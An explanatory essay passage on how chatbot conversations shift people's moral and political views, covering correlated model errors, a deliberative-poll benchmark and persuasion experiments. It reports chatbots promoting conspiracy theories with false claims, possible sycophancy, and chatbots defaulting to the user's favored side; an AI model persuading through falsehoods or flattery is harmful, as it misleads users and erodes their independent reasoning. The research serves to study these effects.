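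### Would a second opinion help?

Someone who distrusts one chatbot might ask several. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven companies on whether one sentence follows from, contradicts or is neutral toward another. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39, so the nine models were worth about 2.2 independent judges. The same calculation puts the limit at about 2.6, however many similar models are added. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% expected if their errors were independent.

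Using models from different companies made little difference, because they shared errors almost as much as models from the same company did. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found a milder version of the problem, in which ten models were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges.

These tasks weren't about morality, and Kohli measured errors against the majority answer of 100 people, which can't serve as a standard of correctness in ethics. Models might be more or less correlated on moral questions. Still, getting the same moral advice from three chatbots should reassure a user far less than getting it from three people with separate experience of the problem.

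Human advisers aren't independent either. Kohli estimated that panels of ten people were worth four to six independent judges, about twice as many as the models. Broomell and Budescu list much higher correlations among human experts, such as 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine and 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modeling. Those figures compare the experts' opinions, not their errors, and two perfect forecasters would also agree perfectly. But a person who asks her mother, her sister and her priest about Rosa's wages may well hear the same opinion three times, and even a single chatbot could tell her something new.

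### What disagreement is good for

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill gave several reasons to value disagreement. An unpopular opinion may be true, or it may contain part of the truth that the popular one leaves out. Even if it is false, people who never have to answer it will forget the reasons for what they believe. The jury theorem supports the first reason, since people who think differently are less likely to make the same mistake.

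People who disagree can also learn from one another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes deliberation as sharing sources. If one person knows about sleep, another about employment law and a third about Rosa's family, talking will make their views more alike, but they will also each have more information to base their views on. A group whose members all started with the same sources gains little from talking.

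A chatbot could bring people's moral views together by adding to what each person already knows, so that they have all considered more, or by replacing their other sources, so that they have all considered the same few things. Their views could end up equally close either way, but only in the first case do people have more grounds for them than before.

Pluralists have a further reason to resist convergence, even when nobody's view is wrong. *The ghost in the machine speaks with an American accent* (Johnson, Dias Duran and colleagues, 2026) defines value pluralism as the view that several values can be legitimate even when they conflict. It distinguishes pluralism from relativism because a pluralist can still call some values more coherent or inclusive than others. For example, one family may think that grown children should take in an ageing parent, while another thinks they should protect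 the parent's independence. If both families come to put independence first because their chatbots do, a reasonable way of life has lost support without anyone correcting an error.

Johnson and colleagues give an early example of how a model can favor one culture's priorities. In 2021 they asked GPT-3, which had far less safety training than current models, to summarize texts from several countries. It turned an account of Australia's gun policy into a warning about threats to liberty. It better preserved the values in United Nations documents that many countries had negotiated.

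But disagreement isn't always worth keeping. Few people think a society would reason better about slavery if more of its members defended it. Buchanan and Powell treat abolition as a clear case of progress, and part of that progress was that a once-common opinion nearly disappeared. The same is true of the belief that husbands may force their wives to have sex. Anyone who measured only the diversity of moral views would count these changes as losses.

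Abolition is also a good example of agreement that counts as evidence. Opponents of slavery included Quakers, evangelical Christians, believers in natural rights and people who had escaped from slavery. They reached the same conclusion in different ways, often against strong economic interests. Rawls later hoped for something similar in politics, an "overlapping consensus" in which people with different religions and philosophies accept the same principles for their own reasons. If one of those reasons turns out to be bad, the others still support the principles, whereas agreement based on one chatbot's argument loses its only support if that argument is bad.

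Pluralists can reply that abolition began as a minority opinion, and that a society without dissenters would never have adopted it. Both sides are right about this example, because diversity of opinion was valuable while people were working out the answer and much less so afterwards. But it is hard to know when people have worked out the answer, since defenders of slavery also thought the matter was settled.

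Mill expected the number of undisputed truths to grow as humanity improved. He wanted teachers to find a substitute for the missing opponents, so that students would still have to answer the best objections. A chatbot could easily raise those objections for anyone who asked, though by default chatbots mostly argue for the side the user already favors.

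## Which tests could tell improvement from convergence or drift?

Researchers can't check moral views directly against the truth, but they might compare how chatbots change people's views with how a process people already trust changes them. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) uses deliberative polls as that process.

### Why use deliberative polls as a standard?

In a deliberative poll, the organizers survey a random sample of citizens about a set of proposals and give them balanced briefing materials. The citizens then discuss the proposals in small groups, question experts who disagree with one another, and answer the same survey again. The political scientist James Fishkin developed the method at Stanford in the 1980s, and organizers have since held more than 150 such polls.

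The main argument for using these polls is that people can accept the process without agreeing on where it should lead. A liberal and a conservative will probably never agree on whether a chatbot should make people more supportive of a wealth tax, but they might agree that reading both sides, questioning experts and talking with opponents is a fair way to change one's mind. If chatbots move opinion in the same direction as this process, that is some reassurance about their influence.

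*Scaling Dialogue for Democracy*, by Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues, describes one of the polls that the benchmark uses. In 2021, 962 Americans deliberated about climate and energy, while another 661 only answered the surveys. The deliberators changed their views significantly on 66 of 72 questions. On many of them, Republican support for climate action rose from around 35% to 55% or more, and Democrats became more favorable to new nuclear plants. People who were most opposed to climate policies at the start also came to agree more with factual statements about climate change, so some of the shift was probably learning.

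Almost all the changes were toward doing more about climate change. Supporters of the method can attribute this to the evidence and critics to a slant in the organizers' materials, and the survey results fit both explanations.

Group discussion can also discourage people from sharing what they know. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2000) discusses how members of a polarizing group become reluctant to mention information that contradicts the emerging consensus. Deliberative polls reduce this risk by mixing people with different views, supplying arguments for both sides and not asking anyone to reach an agreement. In 21 such polls, the average opinion in small groups moved slightly toward the middle of the scale.

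### What DeliberationBench found

Hewitt and colleagues recruited 4,088 Americans and assigned each one of 12 topics, which together covered 65 proposals from four polls between 2019 and 2023. Twenty-nine of the proposals were about taxes, benefits, climate and voting, and 36 were about how chatbots should behave. About three-quarters of the participants discussed their topic with one of six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4. The rest chatted with a model about travel.

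The policy conversations lasted about ten minutes. The researchers' only instruction to the model was not to reveal its name or maker, so it otherwise behaved as it does by default. Individual ratings on a scale from 0 to 10 changed by an average of 0.94 points on the American policy questions and 1.30 on the chatbot questions, counting moves in either direction.

The researchers then compared the average shift on each proposal with the shift in the original poll. Proposals that had gained support in the polls also tended to gain support after people talked with a chatbot about them. This relationship was statistically significant for both sets of questions (p = 0.02 and p = 0.01), but not among people who had talked about travel.

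That contrast is weaker evidence than it seems. The travel group was only a third as large, so chance affected its averages more and any correlation was harder to detect. Hewitt and colleagues found that one relationship was significant and the other was not, but they don't report testing whether the two differed.

People's ratings became more spread out after the chatbot conversations. The standard deviation rose by 0.11 on the American policy questions and 0.10 on the chatbot questions, whereas it had fallen by 0.13 in the polls. The gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican, which had narrowed by 0.31 points in the polls, did not change significantly (+0.03).

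The chatbots moved average opinion in roughly the same direction as deliberation did, but they didn't bring people's opinions closer together. It's less certain that they pushed opinions further apart. Ratings were significantly more spread out after the conversation than before, but the increase did not differ significantly from the change in the travel group (p = 0.07). Some of it may have come from answering the questions twice.

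Hewitt and colleagues suggest that sycophancy could explain the rise, if it is real, but they didn't test this. A more favorable possibility is that people learned enough to form an opinion. Someone who has never thought about ranked-choice voting may answer 5 because she has no opinion, then move to 8 once she understands it, while her equally uninformed neighbor moves to 2. Their views would be further apart and better informed. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, however, an ordinary chatbot narrowed the gap between two sides by about a fifth, so the effect of default conversations on the spread of views may well depend on the question.

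The six models had similar effects, and no difference between them was statistically significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. But each combination of model and topic had only about 43 people, so the study could easily have missed moderate differences. If the models do influence people in similar ways, none of them is shifting its users' views in an unusual direction, but any mistake they share would affect the users of all six.

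### Right direction, wrong reasons

In a later summary, *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?*, Dale, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt acknowledge that a chatbot could move people in the "right" direction for the wrong reasons, such as faulty arguments or a one-sided account. They treat a zero or negative correlation with the polls as a warning sign, but they don't take a high correlation as proof of good influence. They also don't want developers to train models to score well. A developer could raise a chatbot's score by teaching it to push the polls' conclusions with whatever arguments persuaded people, and the score would then no longer measure how well users reasoned.

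All the participants in the polls and the experiment were American, and deliberative polling grew out of Western liberal ideas about democracy. Someone also has to choose the briefing materials, and no choice is perfectly neutral. Polls also go out of date. Hewitt and colleagues left out immigration because the relevant facts had changed. A chatbot might even get a lower score for improving on a poll, for example by mentioning an important fact that the briefing materials omitted.

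The proposals include moral questions, such as whether the government should give every adult $1,000 a month, but they are all about policy. Discussion among strangers is less clearly the right standard for personal moral questions, such as whether to report a colleague or forgive a brother.

### Can chatbots argue either side equally well?

If a chatbot can talk people into a view as easily as out of it, the fact that it persuaded them is no sign that the view is well supported. Chatbots have moved moral judgments in opposite directions. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (Lyu, Kim and colleagues, 2026), they moved people toward rules or toward outcomes, and in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, toward strictness or leniency. But nobody knows the right answers to those cases, so we can't tell whether the better-supported side had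 an advantage.

Conspiracy theories make this easier to test, because most of them are false. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to name a theory they were unsure about. A chatbot then argued for or against it. A fact-checking model classified 91% of the theories as false and 2% as true. The table shows how belief changed, on a scale from 0 to 100, in three of their four experiments. The numbers in brackets show the share of the chatbot's claims that were false.

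| Chatbot | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 (26.5%) | −12.1 (11.8%) |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 (22.8%) | −12.9 (4.5%) |
| GPT-4o told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 (5.9%) | −11.0 (4.0%) |

When the chatbots were free to lie, they were about as persuasive on average when arguing for the false side as for the true one. The true side still had some advantage in the first experiment, where 16% of people who heard the case against their theory moved by at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it.

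Telling the chatbot to be accurate cut the effect of arguing for the theories by about two-thirds but changed the effect of arguing against them little. In 15% of the conversations in which the chatbot was supposed to promote a theory, it didn't, and it often argued against the theory instead. When it did promote the theory, it could still raise belief by selecting true but misleading facts. A rule against false statements therefore helps the better-supported side but doesn't guarantee that it wins.

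This kind of test shows whether persuasion depends on the merits of a view, but it can mislead in both directions. Suppose there are five good considerations for legalizing euthanasia and five against, and each of two chatbots presents one side. A reasonable person who hears only the case for legalization will probably become more favorable to it, and one who hears only the case against will become less so. The experimenter finds that the chatbots persuade equally well, even though both people responded to good reasons. Unequal persuasion is also ambiguous. In 1700, a chatbot defending slavery might have done better than one attacking it, because its listeners benefited from slavery and wanted to hear that it was right.

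A fairer version would have everyone talk with both chatbots, in random order and under the same rule against lying. If people's final views depended on which chatbot they heard last, that would suggest drift. If they reached the same views whichever came first, and could explain why they held them, that would be better evidence that they had weighed the arguments.

### Do better reasons persuade more?

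If people weigh what a chatbot tells them, it should persuade them less when it can't give good reasons. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, tested this with people who believed a conspiracy theory. Belief fell by 10.9 points out of 100 when the chatbot rebutted their evidence, but by only 3.8 points when it had to persuade them without evidence or reasoned argument.

The chatbot's effect did not detectably change when the researchers told it to inform people instead of persuading them, roughly halved the length of its replies, or presented the conversation as a debate. In a second experiment, a single tailored message reduced belief by 11.8 points, compared with 14.6 for a full conversation and 1.4 for an unrelated chat. The evidence therefore seems to account for most of the effect.

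By contrast, in Landes and colleagues' experiments on moral advice, a recommendation alone did about as well as one with reasons, perhaps because the reasons contained little that was new to people.

But people who respond to evidence can also be persuaded by bad evidence. In the experiments that let chatbots lie, a case for a conspiracy theory persuaded people even though around a quarter of its claims were false. To test whether people can tell good arguments from bad ones, researchers would need pairs of arguments matched for length, tone and detail, with a serious flaw hidden in one of them. For moral arguments, people on both sides of the issue should agree on which one is flawed. Otherwise, the test would only measure how often participants share the researchers' opinions.

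If participants changed their views as much after a flawed argument as after a sound one, that would be drift. If sound arguments changed their views more, that would be evidence of improvement, though perhaps only for flaws that an ordinary person can spot.

### Would people stand by the change?

Another test is to tell people how a chatbot changed their minds and then ask for their views again. Suppose a chatbot persuades a woman to oppose the death penalty, and she then learns that it would have argued just as hard in favor if its developer had wanted that. She might drop her new view. If she instead keeps it because she still finds the argument about wrongful convictions convincing, the view is more her own.

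Costello, Pennycook and Rand told some participants beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds. Belief fell by 9.1 points in this group, compared with 10.9 among those who weren't told. The difference wasn't significant, but the experiment could reliably detect only differences of at least about six or seven points, so the warning may have removed as much as half of the effect. A warning also differs from finding out afterwards, when people already have a new opinion to defend.

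In the experiments that promoted conspiracy theories, the researchers afterwards told people that the chatbot had misled them, and a second conversation rebutted its false claims. In the first experiment, belief then fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it started. In the fourth, some people had talked with a chatbot that argued against a theory, and their belief stayed lower even after a correction. So people mostly gave up views that rested on false claims but kept those that rested on better ones.

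This is encouraging, but the correction was itself a persuasive conversation, so the result doesn't show whether people would have abandoned the false belief just from learning how they acquired it. A cleaner test would give them the chatbot's instructions and a sample of what it would have argued for the other side, without trying to persuade them further.

Even then, people may stand by a view out of pride. In the first trolley experiment, most people thought they would have reached the same judgment without ChatGPT's advice, and many of them were evidently wrong. Someone who resents having been steered may make the opposite mistake and reject a good reason because it came from a chatbot.

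### Does the change last, spread and affect behaviour?

Follow-ups, new cases and measures of behaviour show whether a change in moral views extends beyond answers on a questionnaire. They are poor tests of improvement, because a prejudice can last a lifetime, extend to new cases and affect how a person behaves. A good change may also fade, as when someone learns why a charity is effective but forgets by the next appeal.

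Testing people on dilemmas they haven't discussed can still help show what kind of change has occurred. If a conversation about one dilemma alters how someone judges a different one, it has probably changed a principle they hold or how they apply it. In the conspiracy experiments, for example, when the chatbot argued for or against one theory, people's belief in theories they hadn't discussed moved in the same direction.

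Behaviour can change without the view behind it. In the fourth of those experiments, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues had people write a mock social media post before and after talking with one of four newer models. After the chatbots argued against a theory, the share of people who would publicly post in favor of it fell by 24 percentage points. After they argued for one, the share rose by at most 9 points, although private beliefs moved about as far in both directions with three of the four models. (The other, GPT-5.2, mostly refused to promote the theories.)

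The difference in posting appeared even among people whose beliefs had not moved toward the chatbot's position, perhaps because they had become more careful about their reputations. Similarly, a man who talks with a chatbot about immigration might stop making harsh remarks at work but still believe them. An experiment that recorded only his remarks would overstate how much his moral view had changed.

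The climate poll had an unusually long follow-up. A year later, among people who considered climate the most important issue for their vote, those who had deliberated were about 10% more likely than those who hadn't to want Democrats to control Congress. Among people who considered it unimportant, the deliberators were 23% less likely to want this. Fishkin and colleagues conclude that deliberation led people to connect their vote with their views on policy. That may be right, but they asked how important climate was after the deliberation, which could have changed people's answers. The deliberators who called climate important may therefore have differed from the non-deliberators who did so even before the deliberation.

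### A study that could separate the outcomes

No published experiment seems to have followed people through months of ordinary chatbot use, with a randomly assigned comparison group, and measured both the spread of their moral views and the quality of their reasons. Such a study could recruit adults who rarely use chatbots and randomly assign them, for six months, to one of five groups:

- No chatbot.
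- One chatbot. Half of this group would use chatbot A and half chatbot B, two ordinary models that tend to answer some moral questions differently.
- Several chatbots. Each question would go to three models with different leanings, and the user would see all the answers.
- A question-asking chatbot, which would help people examine their own reasons but give no verdict.
- Human discussion, in small groups of people who disagree.

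Participants would bring their own problems, and nobody would tell the chatbots what to promote. At the start, after three and six months, and again a year later, everyone would judge a set of moral cases without AI, report how sure they were, and explain their judgments. Some of the cases would be new each time. Graders from different moral and political backgrounds would score the explanations without knowing what each participant had used.

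The study should also test whether people know the relevant facts and judge similar cases consistently. For instance, it could describe the same broken promise twice, weeks apart, blaming the participant's own political party in one version and the opposing party in the other. It should include a choice with a real cost, such as whether to give up part of a bonus. It should end by presenting each person with a strong objection to one of their views, to see whether they take it seriously.

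The table shows what each outcome predicts relative to the group without a chatbot.

| Measure | Improvement | Homogenization | Drift | Entrenchment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of views | Could rise or fall | Falls | Could rise or fall | Stays the same or rises |
| Users of chatbots A and B | Both give better reasons, whether or not they agree | Views bunch together among users of each chatbot | Each half moves toward its own chatbot's answers | People stay on the side they started on |
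| Reasons, knowledge and consistency | Get better | No prediction | Don't get better | Don't get better |
| Certainty | Rises only where support is stronger | No prediction | No prediction | Rises without stronger support |
| Response to a strong objection | More willing to reconsider | No prediction | No prediction | Less willing to reconsider |
| After learning how the view changed | Most people keep it and can explain why | No prediction | Many people drop it | Most people keep it |

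The homogenization column has many blanks because a fall in the spread of views can accompany either improvement or drift. Combinations of rows are therefore more informative than any single row. Suppose the spread falls by 8% among people who use one chatbot and not at all among people who use several, while both groups' reasons improve equally. That would suggest that improvement doesn't require convergence, and that the convergence comes from relying on a single source. If people who use one chatbot moved toward its answers but explained their views no better than before, that would be drift.

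The other two groups help explain what causes any improvement. If only the question-asking chatbot improved people's reasoning on new cases, practice would probably matter more than good advice. If human discussion did as well as any chatbot, the benefit would come from talking problems through, and AI would mainly make that easier to arrange.

### How many people would it need?

Detecting a change in spread takes more people than most experiments on moral judgment have had. Researchers usually plan for a 5% significance level, which means a 5% risk of finding a difference where none exists, and 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of a given size. With those choices, and ratings that follow a bell curve, the number of people needed in each of two groups is roughly:

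- For a difference in averages: 15.7 ÷ (difference in standard deviations)²
- For a difference in spread: 7.85 ÷ (natural logarithm of the ratio of the standard deviations)²

If chatbot users' average rating differs by 0.1 standard deviations from that of people without a chatbot, the first formula gives 15.7 ÷ 0.01, or 1,570 people per group. If instead the users' standard deviation is 5% smaller, the ratio of the standard deviations is 0.95, its logarithm is about −0.051, and the second formula gives about 3,000 people per group.

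| Difference to detect | People per group |
|---|---|
| Average differs by 0.1 standard deviations | 1,570 |
| Average differs by 0.5 standard deviations | 63 |
| Spread is 5% smaller | 3,000 |
| Spread is 10% smaller | 710 |
| Spread is 20% smaller | 160 |
| Spread is 30% smaller | 62 |

The experiment with rule-based and outcome-based chatbots had about 62 people per chatbot in its first part. By this calculation, that was enough to detect a difference of half a standard deviation between the two groups' averages, but a difference in spread would have had to be around 30% to be detected. In the second part, with about 91 people per group, a difference of about 25% would have been detectable. The Hong Kong experiment was smaller still. When experiments of this size find no fall in spread, they rule out a dramatic convergence but not a modest one, which could still matter a great deal if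 it affected hundreds of millions of people.

The proposed study would need about 15,000 people, or 3,000 in each of its five groups. One group would be split evenly between chatbots A and B, and 1,500 users of each is nearly enough to detect a difference of 0.1 standard deviations between them. Researchers should measure the spread in that group around each half's own average, so that a difference between the halves doesn't hide convergence within them.

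If people's first and last ratings had a correlation of 0.8, comparing how much the spread changed in each group would take about 2,150 people per group instead of 3,000. Asking about many cases would also reduce the number needed, because chance variations in spread would partly cancel out.

Dropout and non-use would increase the number of participants needed. If a third of the participants dropped out, the researchers would have to recruit 4,500 people per group to keep 3,000, and those who stayed might be unusual. If only half of the people given a chatbot used it, a 5% fall among users would be a fall of about 2.5% across the whole group, which would take about 12,000 people per group to detect.

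Random assignment of individuals would also miss any influence that spreads from users to everyone else. A participant in the group without a chatbot still has friends who use one, reads articles that people wrote with AI and may hear a sermon that a chatbot helped to draft. If her views converge with those of chatbot users, the two groups will look alike and the study will find no effect. Assigning whole schools or towns would capture more of this influence, but researchers would have to recruit many towns, including some willing to go without chatbots.
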